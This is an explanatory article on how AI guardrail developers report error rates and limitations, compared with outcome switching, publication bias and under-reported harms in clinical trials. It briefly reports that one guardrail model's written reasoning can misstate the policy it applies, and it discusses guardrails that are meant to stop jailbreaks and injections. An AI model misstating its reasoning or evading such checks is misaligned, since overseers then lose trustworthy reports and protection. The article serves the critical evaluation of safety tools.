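# Selective reporting and self-disclosed weaknesses in AI guardrail releases

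## Guardrails, their error rates and the documents released with them

An AI guardrail is a separate model or filter that labels the text going into or out of an AI system as acceptable or not. Companies add guardrails to chatbots and other products built on large language models to block requests for harmful material, harmful answers, and text meant to make a model ignore its instructions. Developers usually release a guardrail with test results and a list of its limitations. Because they run the tests and write the list themselves, there is room for selective reporting, which means publishing some results and leaving out others because of what they show. Readers who see only the published part can't easily tell whether the admitted weaknesses are the tool's main ones or a selection that suits the developer.

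### From prompt to verdict

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guardrails against jailbreaks (prompts that try to get a model past its safety training), describes a guardrail as a checkpoint that either allows or blocks text. An allowed prompt goes to the model, and an allowed answer goes to the user. If the guardrail blocks either one, the user gets a stock refusal instead of an answer. In the tests for *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), a benchmark of dangerous medical questions, the guardrail checks only the queries, and the model never receives a query that has been classified as unsafe.

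Harm gets through this arrangement only when both the guardrail and the model fail, because the model may refuse what the guardrail let pass. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish the share of attacks that pass the guardrail from the share that end in harmful output from the whole system. For a guardrail that reads prompts, the system's failure rate can't exceed the guardrail's. A developer who publishes only the system's rate credits the guardrail with the model's refusals.

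Inside the checkpoint there is usually a score. Shieldstral, a guardrail that the French company Mistral AI released in August 2026, is easy to follow because the company published the code along with a tutorial, Mistral AI's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral*. The operator writes a policy as a yes-or-no question, for instance whether the content promotes physical violence, and adds some context about how strict to be. The model reads the question together with the text and computes one number for the answer "yes" and one for "no". A standard formula turns the pair into a score between 0 and 1:

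score = exp(yes) / (exp(yes) + exp(no))

The guardrail flags text that scores above a threshold, which is 0.5 by default. A question about exercises for core strength scores 0.003 and a question about hurting someone without getting caught scores 0.986, so any sensible threshold passes the first and flags the second. But a request for a scary story about monsters that eat people, under a policy for a children's educational site, scores 0.531. The guardrail flags it at a threshold of 0.3 or 0.5 and passes it at 0.7.

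Other designs hide some of these steps. Meta's Llama Guard 4 is a language model that writes "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it lists the categories violated, such as privacy or self-harm. *TWGuard* (2026), which describes a guardrail for a particular local language setting, explains that such a tool still has a threshold, fixed by default, and recovers a score from the probability that the model gave to its first word. Smaller guardrails can be plain classifiers, which read a text and return a label. According to *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, Meta's documentation page for one such classifier, the tool takes in 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, and developers should split longer texts into segments and scan each one. Splitting makes false alarms more likely. If each segment has a 1% chance of a false alarm, and the chances are independent, a harmless document of ten segments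 has nearly a 10% chance of triggering one.

In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba also objects to labelling content only "safe" or "unsafe", because what counts as harmful varies between safety policies. A guardrail's error rate therefore depends on the policy used to measure it, and a buyer with a different policy should expect a different rate.

### Error rates

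Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of harmful inputs that a guardrail catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging an input tends to raise both rates and raising it tends to lower both, so an operator can increase recall by accepting more false alarms. The threshold the operator chooses is called the operating point, and it sets both rates. A recall figure is almost useless without its false positive rate, since a filter that flags everything has a recall of 100%.

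A hypothetical guardrail has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 4%, which look respectable. An operator runs it on 10,000 prompts, 100 of which are attacks.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless prompts | 396 | 9,504 | 9,900 |
| All prompts | 491 | 9,509 | 10,000 |

The guardrail catches 95 attacks and raises 396 false alarms. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is therefore 95 out of 491, or 19%. Both published rates are accurate here, but precision is low because the base rate of attacks, meaning how common they are, is low. Four per cent of 9,900 is a bigger number than 95% of 100. The *TWGuard* developers, who had deployed guardrails themselves, reported the false positive rate because false alarms had hurt user experience and raised maintenance costs.

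Developers often publish F1, a single number that combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The invented guardrail has an F1 score of 0.32. On a test set of 5,000 attacks and 5,000 harmless prompts, with the same threshold, its precision rises to 96% and its F1 to 0.95. Both scores are legitimate, but an F1 score from a test set is a poor guide to performance in a product where attacks are rarer. Readers also can't work out precision and recall from F1 alone. An F1 of 0.80 could come from a guardrail whose precision and recall are both 80%, or from one that catches every attack but is wrong in a third of its flags.

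AUC, the area under the curve, measures a guardrail's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold varies, and the area under it is 1 for a perfect guardrail and 0.5 for one that guesses. AUC also equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. This makes it a fair measure of how well a guardrail ranks texts, but it can be a very poor guide to performance at a single threshold. A busy product may need a false positive rate below 1%, a range that covers only one hundredth of the plot's width. A guardrail could catch no attacks in that range and still have an AUC of 0.99.

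Reasonable methods of choosing a threshold give different results. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), a study of formal guarantees for guardrails, gives two thresholds for its classifiers. The "optimal" threshold maximizes the gap between recall and the false positive rate, which treats a percentage point of each as equally important. In the example above, a point of recall is one attack and a point of false positive rate is 99 harmless prompts, and whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm an attack would do. The "pessimistic" threshold is the lowest score of any known harmful example, so it catches all of them, however many false alarms result.

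### What comes with a release

Some developers publish a guardrail's weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, so anyone can run it on any text and at any threshold. Others offer only an interface where customers send text and receive a verdict, so outsiders can study only what it returns.

Shieldstral was released with a blog post, a model card and a technical report. The blog post, Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*, announces the tool and gives its selling points. The model card, Mistral AI's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, is on the download page and covers the model's use, tests and limitations. The technical report, *Shieldstral* by Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), describes the training method at greater length. The headline claim shifts a little within this set. In the blog post's summary the model "outperforms" models up to seven times its size, a line further down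 it "matches" them on text safety, and in the report's conclusion a small model "can match or outperform" much larger ones. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed much the same pattern in October 2025, when it released the weights of a guardrail named gpt-oss-safeguard with a blog post and what it described as a short technical report.

Most people who rely on these documents are not safety researchers. *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026) is written for the platform engineers who have to choose a guardrail when a business deploys an AI application. Many of them will see the developer's figures second-hand. Groq, which hosts models for paying customers, lists Meta's own figures for the smaller Prompt Guard 2 model, an AUC of 99.5% and a recall of 88.7%. Microsoft's model catalogue reproduces Meta's card for the first version, *Prompt Guard 86M*, including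 a passage on limitations that becomes a case for deploying the tool anyway. Journalists are also referred to the developer's documents. When Fortune (2025) reported on the risk that OpenAI's classifiers would give businesses a false sense of security, company representatives pointed the magazine to the blog post and the technical report.

The model card goes back to a proposal by Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which they presented at a conference in January 2019. They had in mind cases like commercial face recognition, where serious errors came to light only after the systems were in use and the people they failed had spoken up. Their remedy was a record of one or two pages with nine sections. None of the nine has the title "limitations". The authors instead asked for limits at several points in the card:

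- Under intended use, developers should name uses that are out of scope, in the manner of a warning label on food or toys. One of the examples is a notice that a model is not for texts shorter than 100 tokens.
- Under factors, they should list the conditions in which performance might foreseeably vary, then the conditions they tested, and explain any difference between the two lists.
- Under metrics, they should justify their choice of measures and of threshold. For a classifier, Mitchell and colleagues recommended giving all the error rates, among them the share of flags that are wrong (81% for the invented guardrail), and saying which ones the developers had put first.
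- The test data should include difficult cases as well as typical ones, and the results should come broken down by group and condition, with confidence intervals where possible.
- A closing section on caveats should mention relevant groups missing from the test data, and any further testing that the results call for.

A developer who did all of this would leave little room for selective reporting, but the template is voluntary. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)". They thought it unlikely, at least in the near term, that anyone could standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones, and they wanted outside audits as well.

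### Where a weakness can appear

The obvious place to look for self-disclosed weaknesses is the limitations section. In Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, the card for the smaller model, that section has three entries. One is a warning that adversaries may develop attacks specifically to get past the tool. This is a generic limitation, one that would apply to almost any guardrail. Another is that the smaller model trails the larger one by a wider margin in other languages than in English, which Meta attributes to the small base model having no multilingual version. This is much closer to a specific limitation, one that names a condition and the size of the failure so that a test could refute it. The card gives the size in a table higher up the page.

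Other weaknesses appear only in tables or in sections on other subjects. The limitations section of OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) for gpt-oss-safeguard lists two weaknesses: classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, and the models are slow and expensive to run. Several pages later, OpenAI reports that the models tended to do worse than the ones they were built from at following higher-ranking instructions when a user's message conflicted with them, and that their written reasoning can misstate the policy they are applying. The report also has a table of results in 14 languages, but OpenAI notes that those tests measured the models in chat, not in classifying content, their intended use.

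A guardrail's error rate sometimes appears in its successor's card. Meta's card for Prompt Guard 2 includes a row for version 1, with an AUC of 0.987 and a recall of 21.2% at a false positive rate of 1%. The older tool therefore ranked prompts well overall but missed almost four attacks in five at that operating point, on a benchmark that Meta keeps private. Similarly, Mitchell and colleagues' sample card for a filter of toxic comments shows version 1 doing badly on comments with words such as "gay" and "lesbian", next to a much better version 5. Users had already complained about the early version by then. A successor's card also comes too late for people who have installed the predecessor, and they may not read it. The download page for version 1, *Prompt Guard 86M*, showed a count of about 4.5 million after Meta had told developers to move to version 2.

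An outsider may report a weakness before the developer does. As a graduate student, Joy Buolamwini noticed that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and other researchers later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. If nobody has reported a weakness, outsiders can't tell whether it hasn't been found or the developer measured it and kept the result private.

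A limitation statement raises three separate questions: whether it is true, whether it is informative, and whether the developer knows something that it leaves out. Mistral AI's card for Shieldstral says, "Reliability varies across languages and domains represented unevenly in the training data." The card's table supports the part about languages. Shieldstral has an F1 of 70.3 on one multilingual set of prompts, where two rivals have 83.9 and 86.1, but is slightly ahead of both on another. The statement appears to be true, but it is barely informative because it doesn't specify which languages are affected or by how much, although Mistral AI had figures that would have let it be more specific. Readers can't tell from the card whether the company has seen worse results in some language; they would need a record of what it tested.

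A statement can also be true and informative but leave out something important. Suppose the developer of the invented guardrail truthfully writes that it catches 95% of attacks at a false positive rate of 4%, a claim an outsider could check in an afternoon. If the developer had also run the tool on a month of live traffic, found that four in five flags were wrong, and published nothing about it, the claim would still be just as true and as easy to check.

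## Outcome switching and unpublished results in clinical trials

Most of the evidence on selective reporting comes from medicine, where outsiders can often compare a published paper with what the researchers planned to measure before they had any results. A clinical trial usually has a protocol, which sets out its design, and an entry in a public registry such as ClinicalTrials.gov. Both should name the primary outcome, which is the main measure for judging the treatment, and the secondary outcomes, which are the other measures the researchers intend to report.

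### Four kinds of bias in one invented trial

Suppose a company tests a migraine drug on 400 people, half of whom get a placebo. The trial's registered primary outcome is the number of migraine days per month after twelve weeks, and one secondary outcome is the same count after four weeks. The drug group has significantly fewer migraine days than the placebo group at four weeks, but about the same number at twelve. Eighteen people on the drug have fainted, compared with three on placebo.

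Outcome switching means reporting measures other than those fixed in advance without disclosing the change. The company would be doing this if it presented the four-week count as its primary outcome and left out the twelve-week count. Every number in the paper could still be correct, so a reader would have to check the registry entry to discover the switch.

Publication bias means that studies with favourable results are more likely to be published. For example, a company might publish a trial of a drug that went well and publish nothing about another trial of the same drug that went badly. The unpublished trial has no paper to compare with its plan, so an outsider needs a list of all the trials that took place to notice that it is missing.

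Spin is misleading emphasis. The company reports both counts and labels them correctly, but it focuses the title and abstract on the early improvement and puts the twelve-week result in a table near the end. A careful reader can detect this from the paper alone. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) classes spin as a bias of presentation but adds that the categories overlap.

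A paper can report a drug's benefits correctly and still under-report its harms. The company could give both migraine counts due prominence, then write that patients tolerated the drug well without mentioning the fainting. The registry entry wouldn't reveal the omission, because the company hadn't planned to measure fainting. The fainting figures would be in the clinical study report, the long internal account of a trial that companies prepare for regulators.

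Prieto and colleagues point out that a difference between a trial's plan and its paper doesn't establish bias by itself. Before seeing any results, the company might have moved its main measurement to four weeks because too many patients were dropping out. Whether the change suggests bias depends on when it happened, whether there was a good reason for it, and whether the paper mentions it.

Undisclosed switching is a problem because it lets researchers pick an outcome that favours the drug only by chance. At the usual threshold for significance, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better than placebo on any one outcome. If a trial has 12 independent outcomes, the chance that at least one favours the drug is 1 − 0.975¹², or 26%. Outcomes in real trials tend to be related, which lowers the figure, but researchers can also vary how they define each one. Prieto and colleagues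 describe a 2018 case study that reanalysed a single trial under eight definitions of bleeding. Under one definition, the odds of bleeding in one group were about a quarter of those in the other, and under another they were nearly equal. The p-values ranged from below 0.001 to 0.89. The case study showed that the choice of definition could have decided the result, but it didn't find that the original researchers had picked a convenient one.

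### The COMPare project

In late 2015, a team at the University of Oxford checked every trial published over six weeks in five leading medical journals and wrote to the journal whenever it found a discrepancy. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) describes the results. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a guideline for reporting trials. Under CONSORT, authors should report every outcome they planned and declare any changes, with reasons.

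For each of the 67 trials, a researcher looked for a pre-trial protocol that listed the planned outcomes. Only 29 trials had a public one, so for the others the team used the last registry entry before the start date. The researcher listed the planned outcomes, searched the paper and its appendices for each one, and noted any new outcomes. A second researcher checked the work, and a senior clinician then repeated it. This took one to seven hours per trial.

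| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Secondary outcomes correctly reported | Undeclared new outcomes per trial | Correction letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annals of Internal Medicine | 5 | 44% | 31% | 6.4 | 5 of 5 |
| BMJ | 3 | 25% | 72% | 8.3 | 2 of 2 |
| JAMA | 13 | 82% | 70% | 4.1 | 0 of 11 |
| The Lancet | 24 | 71% | 65% | 8.0 | 16 of 20 |
| New England Journal of Medicine | 22 | 96% | 47% | 2.9 | 0 of 20 |
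| All | 67 | 76% | 55% | 5.4 | 23 of 58 |

The percentages for the BMJ and Annals come from a handful of trials and are weak evidence about those journals, but the totals are more reliable. Thirteen of the 67 trials left out at least one primary outcome. Together, the trials omitted 367 planned secondary outcomes and reported 365 new outcomes without identifying them as new. Editors at JAMA and the New England Journal told the team that they didn't have space to print every planned outcome, which is hard to reconcile with the many unplanned outcomes they did print.

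COMPare counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the paper declared the change, whatever the reason for it. This rule is lenient, since researchers who switched outcomes after seeing their results could pass by admitting it. The COMPare team relied on the same rule when it added two outcomes to its own study at the end and said so in the paper. Trial authors declared only about 14% of their new outcomes.

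Under CONSORT, researchers may improve a flawed plan as long as they tell the reader. This rule also answers an objection from the editors of Annals, who wrote that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship" and that COMPare seemed to expect trials to be perfectly designed from the outset. The editors also argued that switching did no harm where a trial's main conclusions stood. That may be true of many papers, but a reader can't tell which ones without comparing the pre-specified outcomes with the reported ones.

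Of the 58 trials that needed a correction letter, 35 never had one published. The New England Journal and JAMA rejected all 31 letters they received. The Lancet published most of its letters, after an average of 150 days. The New England Journal's editors said that any interested reader could compare the paper with the protocol and registration, but this can take up to seven hours. The editors made mistakes when they tried it themselves. In one dispute, they insisted that a paper included an outcome reported as missing, because they had confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment ended. The COMPare team knew of two errors of its own among 756 discrepancies.

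Goldacre and colleagues reported each discrepancy in their letters without commenting on motives. Their totals also do not show how often an outcome switch made a treatment look better.

### How often trials switch, and in whose favour

COMPare's numbers are not unusual. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials* (Jones, Keil and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 27 earlier studies of the same kind. In the median study, 31% of trials had a discrepancy between the registered and published primary outcome. The range was 0% to 100%, although the 100% came from a study that could assess only one trial. Among studies that used outcomes registered before the trial began, the median was 41%. A higher figure is to be expected there, because researchers who register late can enter the outcomes that worked.

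A larger review, *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), drew on 89 articles and estimated that 29% to 37% of studies had a primary-outcome discrepancy and 50% to 75% had a secondary-outcome discrepancy. Results varied so much between articles that a new one could plausibly find a primary-outcome rate anywhere from 10% to 68%. Many articles did not record whether researchers had disclosed the change, so these rates include some changes that COMPare would have accepted. They probably don't include many, because where disclosure was recorded, only 4% to 19% of the studies with a discrepancy disclosed one.

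Rates in three other samples run from 23% to 49%:

- Chen, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome*, found a change in 130 of 389 trials that had clearly registered their primary outcomes in advance. The most common discrepancy, in 66 of the 130, was a registered primary outcome that the paper left out or didn't label as primary.
- Pellat, Boutron and Ravaud (2022), in *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer*, found switching in 23 of 101 trials. None of the 23 papers mentioned it.
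- Kapp, Esmail and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials*, found it in 104 of the 212 trials they could check, and only 16 of the papers disclosed it.

The COVID-19 researchers had a reasonable excuse for changing their plans, since knowledge of the disease was growing every month, but that doesn't explain why so few of them mentioned the changes.

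It is harder to establish whether the switches favour the treatment. In the median study that Jones and colleagues reviewed, half of the changes favoured a statistically significant result, but in as many as half of the trials nobody could tell, because the paper gave no figures for the abandoned outcome. In the 2023 review, the share of favourable changes was 49% to 66%. Pellat and colleagues could assess 16 switches and found that six favoured significance. Carelessness would also produce some favourable switches, and it isn't clear how many, so these shares alone can't show whether the switching was deliberate. According to Prieto and colleagues, the trials with changed outcomes in the 2019 sample reported larger treatment effects than the others, which is what selection would produce. But in the 2023 review, trials with a discrepancy were no more likely than others to report significant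 results. That is weak evidence against deliberate switching, because researchers whose planned outcome succeeded had no reason to switch.

### Company money and switching

In one study of cancer drug trials, outcome switching was less common with for-profit funding than with non-profit funding, the opposite of what would be expected if commercial motives explained it. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado (2017), in *Outcome switching in randomized controlled oncology trials reporting on surrogate endpoints*, examined 216 trials from 2015, all of which used a stand-in for survival, such as the time until a tumour grows, as their primary outcome. Overall, 18% had switched outcomes, including 10% of those with for-profit funding and 22% of those with non-profit funding. After adjustment for other features of the trials, the odds of switching with for-profit funding were 0.22 times the odds with non-profit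 funding. The confidence interval was wide (0.07 to 0.74) but excluded equal odds.

Other studies either agree with the cancer study or show no difference. Of the nine comparisons by funding that Jones and colleagues found, one showed less switching in industry trials and eight showed no significant relationship. The 2023 review pooled 22 articles and estimated that industry-funded studies were between 0.61 and 0.91 times as likely as others to contain a discrepancy.

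Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado offer two explanations for the low rate of switching in companies' trials. The first is that companies often hire professional contractors to run their trials, and a well-planned trial needs fewer changes later. About half of the switches in their sample were minor, such as rewording an outcome or choosing one from a list of several, and better planning prevents changes like these. The second is that companies don't publish their disappointing trials. The low rate would then reflect which trials reached the sample.

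How much to trust a company's papers depends heavily on which of the two explanations is right, and counting discrepancies can't settle that. The count does rule out the simple idea that people with something to sell switch outcomes and disinterested people don't. University researchers also gain from positive results, because journals prefer them. And a company with a strong motive to mislead may not need to switch outcomes if it can leave an entire trial unpublished.

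### Trials that never appear

Measuring publication bias requires a full list of trials. For new drugs in the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has one, because a company seeking approval must report the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials. The agency also receives the protocols before the trials start, so a company can't hide a trial or change its outcomes without the agency noticing.

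In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner and colleagues (2008) used FDA reviews of 12 antidepressants to identify 74 trials with 12,564 patients, then searched journals for publications of those trials.

| FDA's verdict on the trial | Published in line with the verdict | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | – | 1 |
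| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Of the 51 trials in published papers, 48 (94%) seemed to show that the drug worked, whereas the FDA judged 38 of 74 trials (51%) positive. The published papers also exaggerated the size of the benefit by 32% overall and by 11% to 69% for individual drugs. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, a later analysis of the same data, puts the share of trials with unpublished results at zero for fluoxetine (Prozac) and 67% for bupropion.

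These antidepressant results are the clearest evidence that whole trials go unpublished because of their findings. The 2008 study couldn't determine whether companies and authors had failed to submit the negative trials, journals had rejected them, or both. The 11 trials published as positive are harder to blame on rejection, because journals accepted those papers.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) published a follow-up to the 2008 study, covering 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. All 15 positive trials appeared in journals as positive. Of the other 15, seven (47%) appeared with their disappointing results clearly reported, compared with 11% for the older drugs. (The follow-up counts four of 37 older trials, while the 2008 abstract gives three of 36.) The gap between the benefit reported in journals and that in the FDA's files halved, from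 0.10 standard deviations for the older drugs to 0.05 for the newer ones. It nearly disappeared when the researchers counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

The remaining eight trials were of two drugs. Five trials of vilazodone and one of desvenlafaxine were unpublished. Two more desvenlafaxine trials, neither of which had succeeded on its own, appeared only in a combined paper that mixed several of the biases defined above. The paper pooled the two trials and handled dropouts with a method other than the primary one, which made the pooled result significant. It reported that result in the abstract but did not report the separate failures until the fifth page of the results section. The other two drugs, both approved in 2013, showed no sign of bias. With four drugs in the sample, the improvement could be due as much to the habits of particular companies as to any general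 change.

Outside drug approval, researchers must rely on registries, which list trials but often lack results. *Dissemination and outcome reporting bias in clinical malaria intervention trials* (2024) traced 544 registered malaria trials and found that 70% had reported some results somewhere. Nobody knows whether the other 30% had bad results, ran out of money or were late, so the FDA's files are much more informative.

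### Harms

The account of harms in a trial report is its closest equivalent to the limitations section of a model card, because in both, people with an interest in a product describe what is wrong with it. *Reporting of Adverse Events in Published and Unpublished Studies* (Golder, Loke and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 28 studies of how much information about adverse events reaches journals. An adverse event is any harmful or undesirable event during or after treatment, whether or not the treatment caused it.

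The best comparisons match a published paper with an unpublished document on the same trial, such as a clinical study report. In the median study, 46% of the published papers contained information on adverse events, compared with 95% of the matching unpublished documents. In the eleven studies that compared the number of adverse events, a reader with only the published versions would have missed between 43% and 100% of them, with a median of 64%. In 24 comparisons of particular kinds of event, including deaths and suicides, the unpublished documents contained more events in 18, the same number in three and fewer in three.

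Although the published record leaves out most of the harms, adding them back seldom changed the conclusion about a treatment. In 20 analyses that pooled several trials, the unpublished data made the estimate of risk more precise in 15, but an increased risk became statistically significant in only three, and a significant risk stopped being significant in one. Golder and colleagues warn against treating this as reassuring, because serious harms are rare, which made the estimates very uncertain to begin with, and 20 analyses are a tiny fraction of the thousands that exist. Their review may also overstate how much harm data goes unpublished, since researchers who find a large gap between published and unpublished harms are more likely to get their findings published.

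Trial reports also describe harms less completely than benefits within the same paper. Of the 251 COVID-19 trials that Kapp and colleagues examined, 51% gave complete results for the primary outcome and 14% described harms adequately. For the colorectal cancer trials, the figures were 53% and 13%. The comparison is a little unfair because an adequate description of harms had to meet six requirements, including stating how the researchers collected the information and who decided whether the treatment caused the harm. But 22% of the COVID-19 trials gave no results on harms at all, and 39% of the colorectal cancer trials gave no information on them.

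None of this establishes intent. The studies that Golder and colleagues reviewed often couldn't explain the discrepancies, and those that offered possible explanations cited incomplete reporting, changes to the planned analysis and different ways of adding up the raw data. The recent progress in reporting antidepressant trials may not extend to harms, because the 2022 follow-up covered only how well the drugs worked. Turner and colleagues note that in the older trials, reports of serious adverse events were often incomplete and inconsistent with the FDA's information.

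### What registration and the law changed

ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. In 2005, the main association of medical journal editors began to require, as a condition of publication, that trials be registered before the first patient enrolled. In 2007, a US law, the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, required researchers to register many trials and post their results.

Results from heart research suggest that registration matters. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials*, collected 55 large trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 published from 2000 on. None of the earlier trials had been registered in advance, while all of the later ones had. Seven of the earlier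 papers had no stated primary outcome.

The obvious explanation is that researchers used to choose their best outcome after seeing the results, and later could not. Kaplan and Irvin support this by noting that 12 of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If researchers had still been able to choose afterward, many of those benefits might have been reported as the main result.

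But every trial in the later group was registered and recent, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the drop. Kaplan and Irvin consider several possibilities. More frequent comparison with existing treatments is an unlikely cause, because the share of trials using a placebo hardly changed, from 60% to 64%. Industry involvement, which 23 of the 25 later trials had, should have pushed results upwards. Better-run trials should have been more likely to detect a real benefit. Publication bias is also a poor explanation, because nearly all trials of this size get published.

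Another possible explanation is that the later trials measured outcomes that are harder to improve. Ten of the 17 early successes were on measures such as blood pressure, weight or the state of an artery, which drugs often improve without preventing heart attacks or deaths. Only four of the later trials used such measures. But the success rate also fell among trials that aimed to prevent events such as heart attacks, strokes and deaths. Sorting the trials roughly by their listed outcomes, 7 of 14 such trials succeeded before 2000 and 1 of 21 after.

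The possibility that the treatments themselves were less effective is harder to rule out. Approvals of new cardiovascular drugs had been falling since about 1998. The number of trials with a significant benefit for total mortality, an outcome that leaves researchers little room for choice, also fell from five to at most one. These numbers are too small to be conclusive, but they suggest that registration accounts for part of the drop and not necessarily all of it.

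Registration can reveal outcome switching only if it happens before the trial. Scott, Rucklidge and Mulder (2015), in *Is Mandatory Prospective Trial Registration Working to Prevent Publication of Unregistered Trials*, checked 181 trials in five psychiatry journals that required prospective registration. Twenty-one were unregistered and 61 were registered late, half of those by a year or more. Others had primary outcomes described too vaguely to check. If these categories don't overlap, readers could compare the registered and published outcomes for only about 60 trials. Late registration had not become much less common by the pandemic, when 37% of the COVID-19 trials were registered after they had begun.

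The legal duty to post results has a mixed record. Turner and colleagues cite studies that found less publication bias among drugs approved after the 2007 law than before it, for heart disease and diabetes and later for several other conditions. Those studies looked only at "pivotal" trials, a label often given to trials after they succeed, so they may have missed the most important failures. The government has enforced the law laxly and, by the start of 2022, had not collected the more than $5 billion in fines that had built up under it. Kapp and colleagues found that, of 164 COVID-19 trials in registries with a place for results, 27 had posted them. This suggests that few researchers post results unprompted, though it doesn't measure compliance with the US law, since many of the trials took place elsewhere and some were only months old.

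Peer review has not stopped outcome switching. Kapp and colleagues compared 78 COVID-19 papers before and after peer review and found the same amount of outcome switching, though one paper had gained a justification for it. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* mentions an experiment in which journals sent peer reviewers the trial's registration details. This made no detectable difference to the number of discrepancies.

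Turner and colleagues would prefer journals to work more like the FDA and see a study's plan first. Under Registered Reports, a journal decides whether to accept a study based on its question and methods, before there are any results to favour or suppress. More than 300 journals offered this by late 2021, but the major medical journals were slow to adopt it.

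## Changed metrics, thresholds and test sets in guardrail results

Guardrail developers have much the same freedom as trial researchers to choose the metric, threshold and test set for the results they publish. A different choice could make the same tool look much better or worse. But researchers detected outcome switching in medicine under conditions that mostly don't hold for guardrails, so the evidence from trials doesn't directly apply.

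### Where the comparison with trials breaks down

COMPare could call an outcome missing because the trial's protocol or registry entry had named it before the trial began. Guardrail developers rarely publish a protocol. If a model card gives an AUC but no recall, a reader can't tell whether the developer planned to report recall and dropped it, or never considered it. Without a public plan, outcome switching is nearly impossible to prove. A developer who fixed no outcomes in advance can't have switched them, but may still have shown buyers only the favorable ones.

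Testing is also far quicker. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes a small guardrail that took a median of 14.3 milliseconds per text in a test run of 77,643 texts. At that speed the whole run takes less than 20 minutes. A developer could try dozens of test sets in a day and publish the results from a few. Such selection resembles publication bias more than outcome switching, because each test set is like a separate trial. Outsiders have no equivalent of the FDA's files to show which test sets are missing.

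Outsiders can check a guardrail with downloadable weights more easily than a clinical trial, because they can't repeat the trial on the same patients but can rerun the guardrail on any text and at any threshold. If the developer's test set is private, though, a rerun has to use other data, and a different result doesn't show that the published one was wrong. If the developer offers only an interface, the model behind it may have changed since the published tests. A rerun can help show how well a guardrail works, but it can't reveal tests that the developer ran and didn't report.

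### Two sets of results for one model

Meta has published results for the first version of Prompt Guard twice. Meta's July 2024 card covers five test sets. Two of them came from the same datasets as the training data, though the model had not trained on those examples. The unfamiliar jailbreaks came from a separate dataset, and the indirect injections, which are instructions embedded in documents, came from the security benchmark CyberSecEval.

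| Test set (2024 card) | Recall | False positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks, same sources as training | 99.9% | 0.4% | 0.997 |
| Injections, same sources as training | 99.5% | 0.8% | 1.000 |
| Unfamiliar jailbreaks, English | 97.5% | 3.9% | 0.975 |
| Unfamiliar jailbreaks, several languages | 91.5% | 5.3% | 0.959 |
| Indirect injections | 71.4% | 1.0% | 0.966 |

In 2025, Meta reported on the card for version 2 that version 1 had a recall of 21.2% at a false positive rate of 1% on a new private benchmark, where its AUC was 0.987. The 97.5% and 21.2% recall figures come from different test sets and operating points, so they need not conflict. The change in operating point alone could account for most of the gap.

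The AUC makes it possible to check this. On a plot of recall against the false positive rate, an AUC of 0.987 leaves an area of 0.013 above the curve. Recall never falls as the false positive rate rises, so it was at most 21.2% everywhere up to the 1% mark. That narrow strip of the plot therefore accounts for at least 0.01 × (1 − 0.212), or 0.0079, of the area above the curve. At most 0.0051 is left for the rest of the plot. If r is the recall at a false positive rate of 3.9%, the strip between 1% and 3.9% accounts for at least 0.029 × (1 − r), so:

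0.029 × (1 − r) ≤ 0.0051, and therefore r ≥ 0.82

Allowing for rounding in the published figures, the limit is about 0.81. So on the private benchmark, version 1 caught about a fifth of the attacks at a false positive rate of 1% and at least four-fifths at 3.9%. Roughly one harmless prompt in a hundred scored higher than most of the attacks, so a threshold high enough to let those prompts through also missed those attacks.

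The figures on the two cards can therefore both be true. Still, a buyer in 2024 who needed a false positive rate of 1% could not have foreseen the drop. Meta advised anyone who found a rate of 3% to 5% too high to raise the threshold or fine-tune the model, but the card didn't say how much a higher threshold would reduce recall.

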